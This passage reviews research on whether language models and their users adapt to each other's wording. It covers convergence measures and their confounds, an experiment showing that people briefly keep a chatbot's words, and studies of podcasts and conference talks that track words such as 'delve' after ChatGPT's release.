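In a live chat, each side reacts to the other, so it is hard to isolate the model's behavior. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, avoided this by using existing dialogues from DailyDialog, film scripts and radio interviews. They had a model rewrite one speaker's turns from the sixth turn on and left the other speaker's words unchanged, so any extra similarity had to come from the model. They could also compare each model reply with what the original speaker said at the same point.

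The study tested 16 versions of the open models Gemma 3 and Llama 3 on the three collections, giving 48 combinations. In 38 of them, the model drew a reliably larger share of its words from the previous turn than the human had. In 30, it matched the length of the previous turn more closely than the human had. The model exceeded the human level of reuse for proper nouns in only 17 combinations. In the radio interviews, models often reused fewer words than the human speakers did.

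Half of the models had only learned to continue text, and the other half had also been trained to respond to requests (instruction tuning). The tuned models generally converged less, although they repeated more proper nouns. Learning to predict text is therefore enough to produce mirroring, even without training to please users, because people's own conversations are repetitive.

### Older models and newer data

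The ChatGPT models in Blevins's sample were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which were several generations old when the study came out. Newer models may mirror their users less. In the experiment with rewritten dialogues, larger models converged slightly less, but the trend was not statistically reliable. A developer could also train a model to increase or reduce its mirroring.

*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a conference abstract from August 2026, covers a much larger and more recent set of 148,484 chats from mainland China and Hong Kong. It reports that the two sides grew closer in meaning in about 77% of chats but further apart in language in about 57%. It describes the adaptation as "asymmetric and AI-led", which could mean that the AI did most of the adapting, as Blevins found, or that it set the style and users followed. The abstract also doesn't name the models, so it doesn't show whether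 newer ones behave differently.

### Drawing closer over a conversation

Blevins also found that convergence rose over the course of a chat in some languages and fell in others. Chen, Guan and Jeong reached a different result in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, which used 1,319 long English chats with GPT-4o, also from WildChat.

Chen and colleagues compared the function words in each user message with those in the model's previous message and with those in a random model message from another chat. The random message controlled for similarity that comes from English usage or GPT-4o's general style. They ran the same comparison for the model's replies. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, users' messages were 0.037 closer to the previous message than to a random one, and the model's replies were 0.068 closer.

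The model did most of its adapting in its first reply, which was 0.171 closer to the user's message than to a random one. After that, the gap settled at a lower level. The users' gap started small and widened by about 0.004 with each message. Of the ten categories of function words, only words like "I" and words like "you" contributed reliably to this widening. GPT-4o uses "I" rarely and "you" fairly often, and users gradually did the same.

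The effect was small, and similarity rose in only 50.2% of the chats. Part of the effect may come from users saying "I" less as a chat goes on, rather than from copying. People also did this in recorded phone calls between strangers, perhaps because they talk about themselves most at the start. On the phone, both speakers cut down together, so neither became more similar to the other. But GPT-4o hardly says "I", so a user who cuts down becomes more similar to it. This explanation doesn't apply to "you", however.

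Both studies can be right, because they measure different things. A user might write "I" in 60% of early messages and 30% of later ones, but at each stage write it equally often whether or not the model has just done so. This user's rate is moving closer to the model's, and the comparison with random messages would detect that. But the directional measure would find zero convergence by the user at each stage, because the model's last message makes no difference.

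Steady convergence can also add up. A user who picks up one new word from every reply responds no more strongly to the tenth reply than to the first, but by then shares ten more words with the model. Blevins makes this point about the two results and notes that Chen and colleagues found the change only in pronouns, in one language and with fewer chats.

Litterer and colleagues think that researchers often confuse overall closeness, turn-by-turn response and closeness that grows over time. They note that the first two can move in opposite directions. Only three of the 25 measures they reviewed capture growth over time, although the main theories of why people adapt to each other both suggest that closeness should grow.

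### Length

Any of these measures can find convergence when neither side has copied the other. In *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) re-examined earlier evidence that people match each other's style and found that message length explained a significant part of it. People tend to answer long messages with long ones, and a long message is more likely to contain almost any word.

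For example, suppose a word appears in 10% of short messages and 50% of long ones. Half of all messages are short, and people always answer short messages with short replies and long messages with long replies. The word then appears in 30% of replies overall but in 43% of replies to messages that contain it. The directional measure would give a convergence of 0.13, about what Blevins found for nouns between people, even though these speakers matched only the length of each other's messages.

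Length is a bigger problem in chat logs because the two sides' messages differ so much in length. In the GPT-4o chats, the median message was 18 words for users and 271 for the model. Nearly every 271-word message includes a preposition, which leaves almost no room to measure convergence on prepositions in either direction. That may be why prepositions produced the smallest difference in Blevins's English results, 0.022 for ChatGPT and 0.018 for users.

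Message length also affects the similarity score described earlier. Litterer and colleagues report that, in one test, length alone could change the score by up to 0.15. Simulations have also shown that the directional measure is biased, especially for very rare and very common words.

### Topic

A shared topic can also look like copying. Suppose one chat in ten is about a lease. In those chats, "tenant" appears at random in 50% of the model's messages and 15% of the user's much shorter ones, and it never appears in other chats. If researchers pool all the chats, "tenant" appears in 15% of user messages that follow a model message containing it but 1.5% of user messages overall, a convergence of 0.135. For the model, the figures are 50% after a user message containing the word and 5% overall, a convergence of 0.45.

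These figures are very close to the 0.141 and 0.442 that Blevins found, and they come from topic and length alone. The size of the gap in nouns is therefore not a reliable guide to how much more the model is adapting. Blevins's asymmetry may still be real, and the experiment with rewritten dialogues is independent evidence that models mirror too much.

Measuring each speaker's usual rate within a single chat would remove much of the effect of topic, but a chat of ten exchanges is too short for this. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee left out pairs of speakers with fewer than ten relevant replies. To check for the effect of topic, they took a set of film scripts with about 220,000 exchanges and compared each line with the partner's line just before it, then with an earlier line from the same conversation. Convergence on function words was always lower with the earlier line, sometimes much lower,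 even though the topic was probably the same. The line just before therefore had an effect that topic couldn't explain. The same check on nouns in chat logs would show how much of the 0.442 and 0.141 depends on the last message.

Another option is to fix the topic in advance. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, decided against using WildChat because they thought its chats couldn't be compared when every user gives the model different instructions. They gave copies of GPT-4o different styles of speaking and had them talk to each other about what makes a good day. The copies' grammar grew more alike, by about as much as in phone calls between people. This is cleaner evidence that a model adapts, but the experiment included no human users.

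### Words that come back to the user

The directional measure also doesn't account for who used a word first. If a user writes "deposit", the model repeats it, and the user writes it again, the user's second use counts toward the user's convergence.

The more a model mirrors its users, the more often this will happen. In the worked example, the model used the noun 200 times, and 40 of those uses came just after the user's. Suppose 20 of the user's 30 matching replies followed those 40 echoes. Only 10 matching replies then followed the model's other 160 uses, a rate of about 6%, barely above the user's usual 5%. Nearly all the apparent convergence would have been the user continuing to use their own word. Counting only words that the model introduced would avoid this mistake.

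The same error can inflate the model's score when the model repeats a word that the user got from it. But models seem to echo more than users do, so the error probably makes users look more influenced than they are.

### Does asymmetry show power?

If one partner does most of the converging, the other may have more power. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found evidence for this in about 240,000 exchanges between Wikipedia editors and 50,000 between lawyers and Justices at the US Supreme Court. They measured convergence on eight kinds of function words. Lawyers converged to Justices more than Justices did to lawyers, and they converged most to Justices who went on to vote against them, the ones they most needed to persuade.

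On Wikipedia, editors converged more to administrators, who have special powers such as blocking other editors, than to ordinary editors. But administrators also converged to other people more than ordinary editors did, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Future administrators already did this before their promotion, so it may be a trait that helps people get elected. After promotion they converged less than before, and other editors converged more to them. These changes are better evidence for an effect of status than the comparison between groups, because they are measured in the same people before and after promotion.

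Xu, Cole and Reitter (2018), in *Not that much power*, reanalysed both sets of conversations. They reproduced the effect of power for some kinds of words, then controlled for the length of the message each speaker was answering. The effect disappeared on Wikipedia, even though they had kept only the five kinds of words that showed it best. It reversed in the Supreme Court, where speakers converged less to the more powerful side. Xu and colleagues suspect that the original result came from a link between power and message length.

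They didn't re-examine the promoted editors, so that result still stands, but it would be unwise to infer power from a convergence score when message length alone can change the conclusion. The reverse pattern is also plausible, since powerful people may converge to be understood.

The inference is weaker still with chatbots. If the side that converges more has less power, ChatGPT has less power than its users. That fits its role as an assistant, but the model's convergence largely reflects how it generates text, whereas a lawyer who adapts to a Justice wants something from the Justice. Other signs of status conflict. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) cites a hypothesis that people with more power say "I" less. Users of GPT-4o said "I" less as their chats went on, which would suggest that they were gaining power. But this also brought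 them closer to the model, which would suggest that they were losing it.

### How a model that mirrors everyone can still shift them

Because a model starts each chat unchanged, it can have a more lasting effect on its users than they have on it, even if it adopts their words more often than they adopt its words. It can also draw its users toward the same word. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 programmers each ask a model about the divisions between parts of a program. Of these, 500 call them "boundaries", 300 call them "interfaces" and 200 call them "edges". The model adopts the programmer's word in 900 of the chats. In the other 100 it says "seams", and 20 of those programmers start using that word.

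The model switched to a user's word 900 times, and only 20 users switched to the model's word. The model's switches were spread across three different words, but all 20 users adopted the same one, "seams". If they keep using it, a word that none of the 1,000 programmers used before will have 20 speakers, while the model will be no more likely than before to use any of the users' words.

A model can have a high convergence score and still often introduce a word itself. In the worked example, the model scored 0.60, yet 160 of its 200 uses of the noun came when the user's last message had not contained it. The score is high because the model nearly always repeats the noun when a user has just written it, but users seldom write it.

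Mirroring does reduce the effect. If the model had said "seams" to all 1,000 programmers and the same one in five had adopted it, 200 would have started using the word rather than 20. The shift would vanish if the model offered different users different words, or if it mostly supplied words they were already using. To tell whether a model is making its users' wording more alike, researchers therefore need to know how often each side adopts the other's words, which words users adopt, and whether different users adopt the same ones.

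## Whether a chatbot's words stay with a person after the conversation

A model that mostly adopts its users' words can still change how they talk if users keep a few of its words after the chat. Chat logs can't show whether this happens because they end with the conversation. Yakura and colleagues had found that words ChatGPT favours became more common in podcasts. They then ran a preregistered experiment to test whether a short conversation with a chatbot is enough to change a person's choice of words afterwards.

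### The picture game

In April 2026, 496 adults played an online game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw six pictures and chatted with the chatbot to work out which one it was describing. After choosing a picture and learning whether it was correct, the participant recorded a spoken description of the right picture.

Each of these pictures showed an object, an action and a quality, each of which could go by two names, such as "mug" or "cup", "repair" or "fix", and "fractured" or "cracked". The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to use only one name from each pair. If a participant asked about a cup, a chatbot assigned "mug" was supposed to reply with "mug". Each participant encountered nine pairs of synonyms, and each pair came up in four rounds.

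Participants spent the next three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles. Then, without the chatbot, they described three new pictures that together covered all nine word pairs. They had to imagine that another person would use the descriptions to pick out the pictures in a future game. Finally, they looked at a picture for each pair and chose the word they preferred.

| | Chatbot's word | Other word | Difference |
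|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions during the game | 61% | 17% | 44 points |
| Descriptions of new pictures afterwards | 58% | 23% | 36 points |
| Choice between the two words | 63% | 37% | 26 points |

(The descriptions don't add up to 100% because participants could use both words or neither. The second difference is 36 rather than 35 because of rounding.)

About four-fifths of the difference from the game remained after the puzzles, and it appeared with nouns, verbs and adjectives. The difference was smaller when participants chose between the two words, perhaps because seeing both removes the advantage of the one that comes to mind first. If so, part of the effect on the descriptions came from ease of recall rather than a preference for the chatbot's word.

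Before that last task, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything about the chatbot's language. Only 15 of the 496 noticed the pattern, which Yakura and colleagues take as a sign that the change was implicit rather than deliberate. But someone who deliberately copied the chatbot's use of "mug" might not have thought the word worth mentioning. The answers are therefore good evidence that few people worked out what the experiment was testing, but weaker evidence that they copied the chatbot unintentionally.

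### What the chatbot caused

Yakura and colleagues randomly chose which word of each pair a participant's chatbot would use, so people's existing preferences can't explain the results. Suppose that 70% of people naturally say "cup", 30% say "mug", and the chatbot has no effect. Participants whose chatbot says "cup" will match it 70% of the time, and those whose chatbot says "mug" will match it 30% of the time. Across two groups of equal size, that averages to 50%, so a match rate far from 50% has to come from the chatbot.

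However, the chatbot didn't cause all of the 58%. When describing new pictures, participants used one word or the other about 81 times per 100 opportunities (58 plus 23). If they would have mentioned the same things without meeting the chatbot, each word would have averaged about 40 uses. On this estimate, the chatbot added roughly 18 uses of its own word, or about three in ten of that word's uses. The experiment had no group that described the pictures without playing the game, so the chatbot's effect can't be measured directly.

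The experiment also had no group with a human partner, so it can't show whether a chatbot's words last longer than a person's. Yakura and colleagues call their 36-point effect comparable to effects in studies of human dialogue, and cite the map experiment by Suffill and colleagues as one example. But participants in that experiment were still talking to their partner when their word choices were measured. It is fairer to compare the 44-point difference during the picture game with the equivalent 52-point difference in the map experiment.

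The chatbot was also instructed not to repeat a participant's synonym, whereas ordinary chatbots readily repeat their users' nouns. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a model keeps using its own word. In everyday use, this may be most common when the user hasn't supplied one.

### A pact or a stronger memory

If participants had used the chatbot's words only because of a conceptual pact with it, they should have used them less for someone else. In Brennan and Clark's third experiment, speakers kept detailed terms such as "the loafer" 48% of the time with the same partner and 18% with a new one, according to *Speakers extrapolate community-level knowledge from individual linguistic encounters* (Tobar-Henríquez, Rabagliati and Branigan, 2021). The effect of the chatbot's words fell much less, even though participants were no longer talking to the chatbot and were imagining a human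 listener.

Yakura and colleagues explain this by entrenchment, in which repeated exposure to a word, or repeated use of it, makes it lastingly easier to produce, whoever is listening. Priming has this effect only for a while. Entrenchment would explain why "mug" carried over to new pictures and a new listener, and why people kept using the word when they had nothing to gain from it.

But even a speaker thinking carefully about the new listener would have had no reason to switch back. The researchers chose pairs in which both words were familiar and similarly formal, and anyone who knows "cup" also knows "mug". "The loafer", by contrast, gave detail that a new partner didn't need when there was only one shoe. The two experiments therefore differ in how much reason speakers had to drop the term, as well as in what kind of partner had used it.

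The imagined listener was also a future player of the same game, not a complete outsider. In *Respect the code*, Hawkins, Liu and colleagues report that speakers expect new conventions to extend to other members of a group, but not beyond it. Participants may have assumed that "mug" was the word players used. Asking them to describe the same pictures to a friend who had never heard of the game would have been a harder test.

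Participants also had several chances to say the chatbot's words aloud during the game, so some of the strengthening may have come from their own speech, and it is unclear whether reading alone would have been enough. For grammar, hearing may be enough. Bock, Dell and colleagues (2007) found that people's tendency to reuse a sentence structure persisted whether they had heard the structure or spoken it. They regard this as implicit learning, in which experience with language changes how people later produce it without their trying to learn.

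The biggest uncertainty is how long the influence lasts. The results show influence in a minimal sense, but the change had to last only a few minutes. Over so short a delay, priming that fades slowly would produce the same results as entrenchment. Yakura and colleagues describe their evidence as an early signal.

### How long people keep each other's words

Studies of conversation between people can at least show whether words last when speakers have some reason to drop them. Tobar-Henríquez and colleagues used words that people understand but seldom choose, such as "papa" for a potato, which most Spaniards call "patata". In an online game, 160 Spaniards took turns naming pictures with a scripted program that they thought was another person. The program always used the less favoured word first. Participants then waited two minutes and named the same pictures for a supposed second partner,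 who never named those pictures.

When other Spaniards named the pictures without a partner, they gave the less favoured word first 4% of the time. Participants used it 50% of the time with the first partner and 34% with the second. These are increases of 46 and 30 points over the 4% baseline, so about two-thirds of the effect remained with the second partner. An experiment with 160 Mexicans found nearly the same rates, 54% and 35%.

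These rates are better evidence of a partner's influence than the 58% in the chatbot experiment, because people would rarely have used the words otherwise. They also show that people can keep using a partner's words after a conversation even when the partner isn't a chatbot.

The Spanish participants seldom kept a word they had only heard. They had used about half of the less favoured words with the first partner, and they repeated 70% of those with the second. This alone would give a rate of 35% with the second partner, close to the actual rate of 34%. Saying a word may have fixed it in memory, or people may have said the words they already found natural and then kept saying them.

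Tobar-Henríquez and colleagues also varied where the partners supposedly came from. Spaniards took up words from Latin Americans about as often as from other Spaniards (52% against 49%). But those who had taken up a Latin American's word kept it 71% of the time with a second Latin American and 57% with a Spaniard. Mexicans who had taken up an Argentinian's word kept it 73% of the time with another Argentinian and 62% with a Mexican. The participants seem to have learned something about how the other community talks, which affected whom they later used the word with.

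People might likewise learn "mug" as a word to use with chatbots. If so, they would use it more with a second chatbot than with a friend, even though their uptake in the first chat would look ordinary. In the picture game, the effect carried over to an imagined human, but Yakura and colleagues didn't include a second chatbot for comparison.

Prestige is another possible reason to keep a word. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people see a language model's wording as articulate and authoritative, which could make a word like "delve" attractive. Their experiment didn't test this, and "mug" has little or no more prestige than "cup". Tobar-Henríquez and colleagues compared Mexicans whose first partner supposedly spoke a higher-status variety of Spanish with others whose partner supposedly spoke a lower-status one, and found no reliable difference in how many words people took up or kept.

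Age may matter more. *Older adults adapt their lexical choices based on their beliefs*, a 2024 conference abstract, describes a similar game with 160 adults aged 60 to 79 and 160 aged 18 to 39. The older adults took up less favoured words 57% of the time and kept them with a second partner 46% of the time, compared with 28% and 18% for the younger adults. Participants in the chatbot experiment had a mean age of about 40, and their average result could hide a similar age difference.

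In the longest of these studies of word choice, *Lexical alignment persists across a 12 h interval*, Qiu, Ball, Gaskell and colleagues (2026) had 82 people match and name pictures, then name pictures again 12 hours later. Participants still tended to use their partner's words. Sleeping in between made no difference, although sleep often helps people retain what they have learned. Qiu and colleagues interpret the result as a lasting memory of the words a particular partner used. Such a memory could lead people to reuse a word with that partner without using it more elsewhere, so persistence over 12 hours isn't necessarily entrenchment.

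### Evidence from grammar

Most of the evidence on delays of more than a day concerns people's tendency to reuse a sentence structure they have just heard. This tendency is stronger when they also reuse the verb. *The role of explicit memory in syntactic persistence* describes work by Hartsuiker and colleagues, who found that the basic effect remained strong after six unrelated trials, but the extra effect of a repeated verb faded quickly with two or more unrelated trials in between.

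*Structural Priming Treatment in Aphasia* reports that the basic priming effect can last several weeks. It adds that newer studies have detected the extra effect of a repeated word after several intervening sentences, so that effect may last longer than researchers had thought.

Results after a week or more are mixed, however. In *Comprehension priming in Chinese EFL learners’ reflexive pronoun interpretation*, reading example sentences affected how learners understood words like "himself" immediately afterwards, but not a week later. The paper cites earlier work in which children's use of the passive was still affected after a week, and other work in which an effect lasted a month. It suggests that its 15 example sentences may have been too few, since learners in a different study showed an effect a week after seeing 18.

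These studies don't show how long a person would keep saying "mug", because they concern grammar rather than word choice. Speakers have only a few ways to arrange a sentence but many words to choose from, and repeating a verb strengthens the effect on sentence structure, not on the choice of verb. The studies do show that a few examples can sometimes change how people talk weeks later, so a chatbot could plausibly have a lasting effect on someone's speech. They also show that an effect can be clear on the day and gone within a week.

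### What a longer test would have to find

A longer-term test could keep the random assignment and the picture game but have people describe new pictures a week or a month later. Researchers should test different people at each delay, because anyone who says "mug" in an early test gets extra practice with it. During the delay, participants would hear both "mug" and "cup" from family and colleagues.

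Participants should give the later descriptions to someone unconnected with the game, preferably as part of a task they don't associate with it, because the old setting might remind them of the chatbot's words. Some of the words should be ones that participants seldom used before the game. Some listeners should use the alternative first, so that participants who keep the chatbot's word have to use a different word from their listener's. A group that never talked to the chatbot would show how often people use each word anyway, and a group with a human partner would show whether learning a word from a machine differs from learning it from a person.

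If the chatbot's word has become entrenched, people should still use it more than the alternative in these conditions, and the difference should be larger for people who encountered it more often. If the difference returned only when participants played the game again, they would probably be remembering the game or the partner. If it had disappeared in every condition after a week, the 36 points would look more like priming that fades slowly.

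Even then, a single session might be too little exposure to rule out entrenchment. Each pair of words came up in only four rounds of the picture game, but someone who uses a chatbot every day could see a word it often uses hundreds of times in a year. Some participants should therefore play on many days before the final test. The margin of error on the 36 points was about 2.5 points either way, so if most participants came back, a group of similar size could probably detect a lasting difference of four or five points.

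## Whether models have changed how people speak

If regular use of a chatbot makes its words habitual, people should now say those words more often than they did before chatbots became popular. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so researchers can compare how people talked before and after that date.

Changes in writing have been easier to find than changes in speech. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) counted words in 26.7 million abstracts, mostly of biomedical papers. "Delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in 2020 and 14.38 times in 2024, almost 70 times as often. "Underscores" became ten times as common. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words a GPT model overuses had also become more common in news writing, while matched comparison words had not.

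But a model may have written these words, as with the pasted email. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) suggests that many writers keep a model's "underscore" because it sounds right in a paper, but are more likely to replace "delve". Whether writers accept or reject a model's word is weak evidence of the words they would choose on their own.

Speech is better evidence than writing, provided nobody is reading aloud, because speakers in an unrehearsed conversation have to come up with the words themselves. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) reports model-written passages in parliamentary texts, so a politician who says "delve" in a speech may be reading model-generated text.

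### Finding a model's favourite words

Before counting anything, researchers need a list of words that models favour. Yakura and colleagues took texts from before ChatGPT, such as scientific abstracts, emails and student essays, and asked GPT models to polish, improve or clarify them. They then compared how many texts contained each word before and after editing. The comparison uses odds, meaning the share of texts that contain a word divided by the share that don't:

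GPT score = ln(odds after editing ÷ odds before editing)

Suppose a word appears in 1 abstract in 1,000 before editing and in 100 afterwards. Its odds rise from 1/999 to 100/900, a factor of 111, so its score is about 4.7. A word that editing neither adds nor removes scores zero. Yakura and colleagues' main analysis used only scientific abstracts and three early models. "Delve" scored highest, at over 4, and "underscore", "boast" and "meticulous" were among the words that scored above 2.5. The scores describe how the models edit abstracts, and a chatbot giving advice about a difficult boss may favour other words.

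Juzek and Ward instead started with words that had spiked in abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason, then kept the 21 that ChatGPT also overused when it wrote abstracts. Almost all of the 21 were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. If such words keep becoming more common in speech, the earlier trend may be the whole explanation. The GPT score doesn't depend on whether a word was becoming more common, but models could still overuse words that were, so both lists need a comparison that accounts for earlier trends.

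### Where the favourite words come from

Juzek and Ward found their 21 words far less often in Wikipedia, news text and other scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's abstracts, which suggests that the model isn't simply repeating its training text. They also found no sign that the words are especially common in any one variety of English, which counts against a popular theory that "delve" came from Nigerian workers who rated the model's answers.

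Another possible source is learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's replies and developers train it to produce more of the kind those people prefer. In a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward had two versions of Meta's Llama model continue the same 9,853 abstracts. The version trained only to predict text used "underscore" as a verb 4.3 times per million words, compared with 124.9 for the version that had also learned from human feedback. The second version had been through other kinds of training as well, so the comparison shows that the preference arose late in training but not which kind of training produced it.

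Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters like these words. They recruited 400 people in the Global South, because companies often hire raters there, and 90% of the participants were in Africa. Participants chose between two abstracts of about the same length, one with many of the favoured words and one with few. They chose the abstract with more of them 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treated all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allowed for differences between people and between pairs, but it tested whether the share differed from zero rather than from 50%. Its figures imply a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the raters may have had no preference. A slight preference could still matter if training amplified it. Human feedback is a plausible source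 of the favourite words, and the two versions of Llama are better evidence for this than the ratings are.

If raters are the source, the model's use of "delve" would reflect the taste of the people who happened to rate its responses, and nobody at OpenAI would have had to decide that users should see the word more often.

### The podcast study

To find out whether people had begun to say these words, Yakura and colleagues sampled about 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026. They kept episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking, then removed those that sounded scripted, which left 824,634. To identify scripted episodes, they had three people rate 399 episodes by how often the speakers hesitated, corrected themselves or used fillers, and trained a program to classify episodes the same way. The program was correct about 90%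 of the time.

They transcribed every episode with the same software instead of using YouTube's transcripts, in which "um" suddenly becomes more common around May 2020, probably because YouTube changed its software. They then used a language model to discard uses of a word in the wrong sense, such as "swift" in "Taylor Swift".

For each word, the researchers calculated the share of episodes that contained it each month and compared this with a synthetic control, an estimate of what that share would have been without ChatGPT. The control is a weighted mix of other words' shares that had followed the same path as the word's own share for six years before the release. As a simplified example, suppose that "delve" had always tracked a mix of 60% of one word's share and 40% of another's. If those words now appear in 2% and 1% of episodes, the control predicts 1.6% for "delve". An actual share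 of 2.3% would be 44% higher than predicted.

The method works only if ChatGPT hasn't affected the comparison words. Yakura and colleagues therefore used words with GPT scores near zero and left out the 20 closest in meaning to the word they were studying. If people began to say "delve" instead of "explore", they would use "explore" less, and a control that included it would exaggerate the rise of "delve".

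| Podcasts | "Delve" 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | "Delve" in the last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 44% above control | 15% below |
| Education | 32% above | 11% below |
| Business | 31% above | 30% below |
| Sample from all categories | 9% above | 35% below |

The margin of error on the 44% rise runs from 22% to 63%. Of the rises in education and business, one just missed the usual threshold for significance and the other just passed it. The 9% rise in the general sample was weak, and in sports podcasts "delve" was 7% below its control. The effect is therefore clear in only one kind of podcast, whose speakers probably had the most contact with language models.

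Even on science podcasts in early 2024, most uses of "delve" were not due to ChatGPT. If 144 episodes contain the word when the control predicts 100, and the control is right, then ChatGPT accounts for 44 of them, or about 31%.

Yakura and colleagues then looked beyond "delve" to 3,535 words. Of the 36 with the highest GPT scores, 28 became more common after the release relative to their controls, 13 of them credibly, meaning the true change was very unlikely to be zero or less. The other eight became less common, two of them credibly. The average rise was largest for the highest-scoring words and shrank as lower-scoring words were added, as one would expect if ChatGPT were the cause. Leaving out "delve" made little difference.

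The average change for the 36 words was modest. Their use grew about 7% a year faster than before, relative to their controls. At that rate, a typical word would be about 11% above its control after 18 months. Yakura and colleagues also report a median peak of about 50%, but that figure measures each word at its highest point.

Words that ChatGPT avoids became less common in scientific papers but not in speech. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined 2.5 million full texts and found that plain words such as "good" and "happen" had declined. "Underscore" became more common in papers but less common in podcasts. These differences make sense if models edit papers directly, adding and removing words, while speakers only pick up words they have encountered often. Entrenchment strengthens a word that people encounter, but it doesn't obviously weaken one they encounter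 less.

### Testing the podcast result

A gap between a word and its control could arise by chance, so Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis on 100 of the comparison words, treating each as if ChatGPT had favoured it. Allowing for how well each control had matched its word before ChatGPT's release, none of these words diverged from its control afterwards as sharply as "delve" did.

They also tested 28 false release dates, all earlier than the real one. On average, the 36 favourite words showed almost no change in trend at these dates, and the change at the real date was larger than at any of them. This is good evidence that the words were not simply continuing an earlier rise. It is weaker evidence than 28 independent tests would give, because each test used the 18 months after its date, and neighbouring dates share 17 of those months. The largest change, however, was at a date in September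 2023, ten months after the release. People may have needed time to pick up the words, or something else in 2023 may have contributed.

More seriously, some of the words may not have been spontaneous. The program that screened out scripted episodes checked only audio from the middle of each one, deliberately avoiding introductions. But the remaining episodes average 54 minutes, so the transcripts evidently covered whole episodes, and a single use anywhere was enough for an episode to count. A host might read out an introduction written by ChatGPT, such as "today we delve into the science of sleep", and then chat freely for an hour. The episode would pass the screen, and its "delve" would count as spontaneous.

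Yakura and colleagues checked that the rise of "delve" doesn't come from a few podcasts that use it heavily, but their check wouldn't detect whether many hosts had started to write introductions with ChatGPT. Counting the words again without the first and last few minutes of each episode would show how much this matters.

### A smaller study of podcasts

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek reached a more cautious conclusion in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*. They collected 1,326 episodes of 17 conversational podcasts about science and technology, totaling 22.1 million words, and compared those from before 2022 with those from after. They looked for 34 words and found 20 of them.

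On average, those words became about 23% more common, while 87 of their synonyms rose by only about 3%, which could easily be chance. Individually, only five words rose significantly ("surpass", "boast", "strategically", "align" and "significant"), and two that people often associate with ChatGPT, "realm" and "crucial", fell significantly. "Align" may have risen because podcasters were discussing how to align AI with human values.

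"Delve" rose by 47%, from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, but the increase was not statistically significant. The figures imply only about 31 uses before and 50 after, too few to rule out chance. The absolute change was also small, at roughly one extra "delve" in every 44 episodes.

Anderson and colleagues took equal numbers of episodes from each podcast before and after 2022, so that differences between podcasts wouldn't affect the result. But the episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast got much longer, so its share of the words rose from 21% to 31%. If Fridman and his guests have always said "surpass" more often than people on the other podcasts, the word would appear to become more common even without anyone changing how they talk.

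Anderson and colleagues say they can't establish the cause, because they have no estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT. Many of the words they studied were already becoming more common in writing, and might have become fashionable in speech anyway, as "awesome" once did. Even then, models could have sped up the change.

### Conference talks

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, compared writing and speech from the same community, using more than 30,000 abstracts and 1,000 talks from machine-learning conferences. They tracked eight words that ChatGPT favours, including "significant", "crucial" and "comprehensive". Use of the eight words increased in both abstracts and talks, though less in talks. Their use in talks still grew far more between 2021–2022 and 2024 than that of most groups of equally common words.

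Geng and colleagues accept that some speakers may have used a model to prepare their conference talks. The topics of the talks also changed. One of the eight words is "capabilities", and researchers had good reason to discuss the capabilities of language models in 2024. Yakura and colleagues found a similar rise in "delve" in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, but those speakers may also have used scripts.

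| | Yakura and colleagues | Anderson and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 824,634 podcast episodes | 1,326 podcast episodes | About 1,000 conference talks |
| Period after ChatGPT | Mainly the first 18 months | 2023 to 2025 | Up to 2024 |
| Compared with | A synthetic control for each word | Synonyms | Equally common words |
| Result | Most favourite words rose, "delve" clearly | Moderate average rise, "delve" not significant | Eight words rose as a group |

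The two podcast studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Their estimates of the rise in "delve" in science and technology podcasts, 44% and 47%, are nearly the same, but only the larger study had enough episodes to distinguish such a rise from chance. One study counts episodes that contain the word and the other counts uses, and they cover different periods. Anderson and colleagues averaged over three years in which "delve" first rose and then fell, so their figure could understate the peak.

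The two studies also chose their comparison words in opposite ways. Anderson and colleagues used synonyms, which share the topics of the favourite words but may become less common as the favourite words replace them. Yakura and colleagues excluded close synonyms for that reason, but this meant comparing "delve" with words that shared only its history of use. A rise relative to both kinds of comparison word is more convincing than a rise relative to just one.

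### How a word can reach a speaker

Someone who says "delve" on a podcast may have picked it up from chatting with a model, reading text that a model wrote, or hearing other people say it. All three could be influence from models, if the person wouldn't otherwise have used the word. But only the first is entrainment with a model, because entrainment happens between conversation partners, and someone who picks up the word from a colleague is entraining with the colleague.

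Many people have had the chance to pick up such words from reading. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the American Pew Research Center ran an AI detector on 490,000 English-language webpages. Of the pages collected in July 2026, 10% showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. According to Pew, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, so the 35% may not hold for all new pages. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which people had presumably written.

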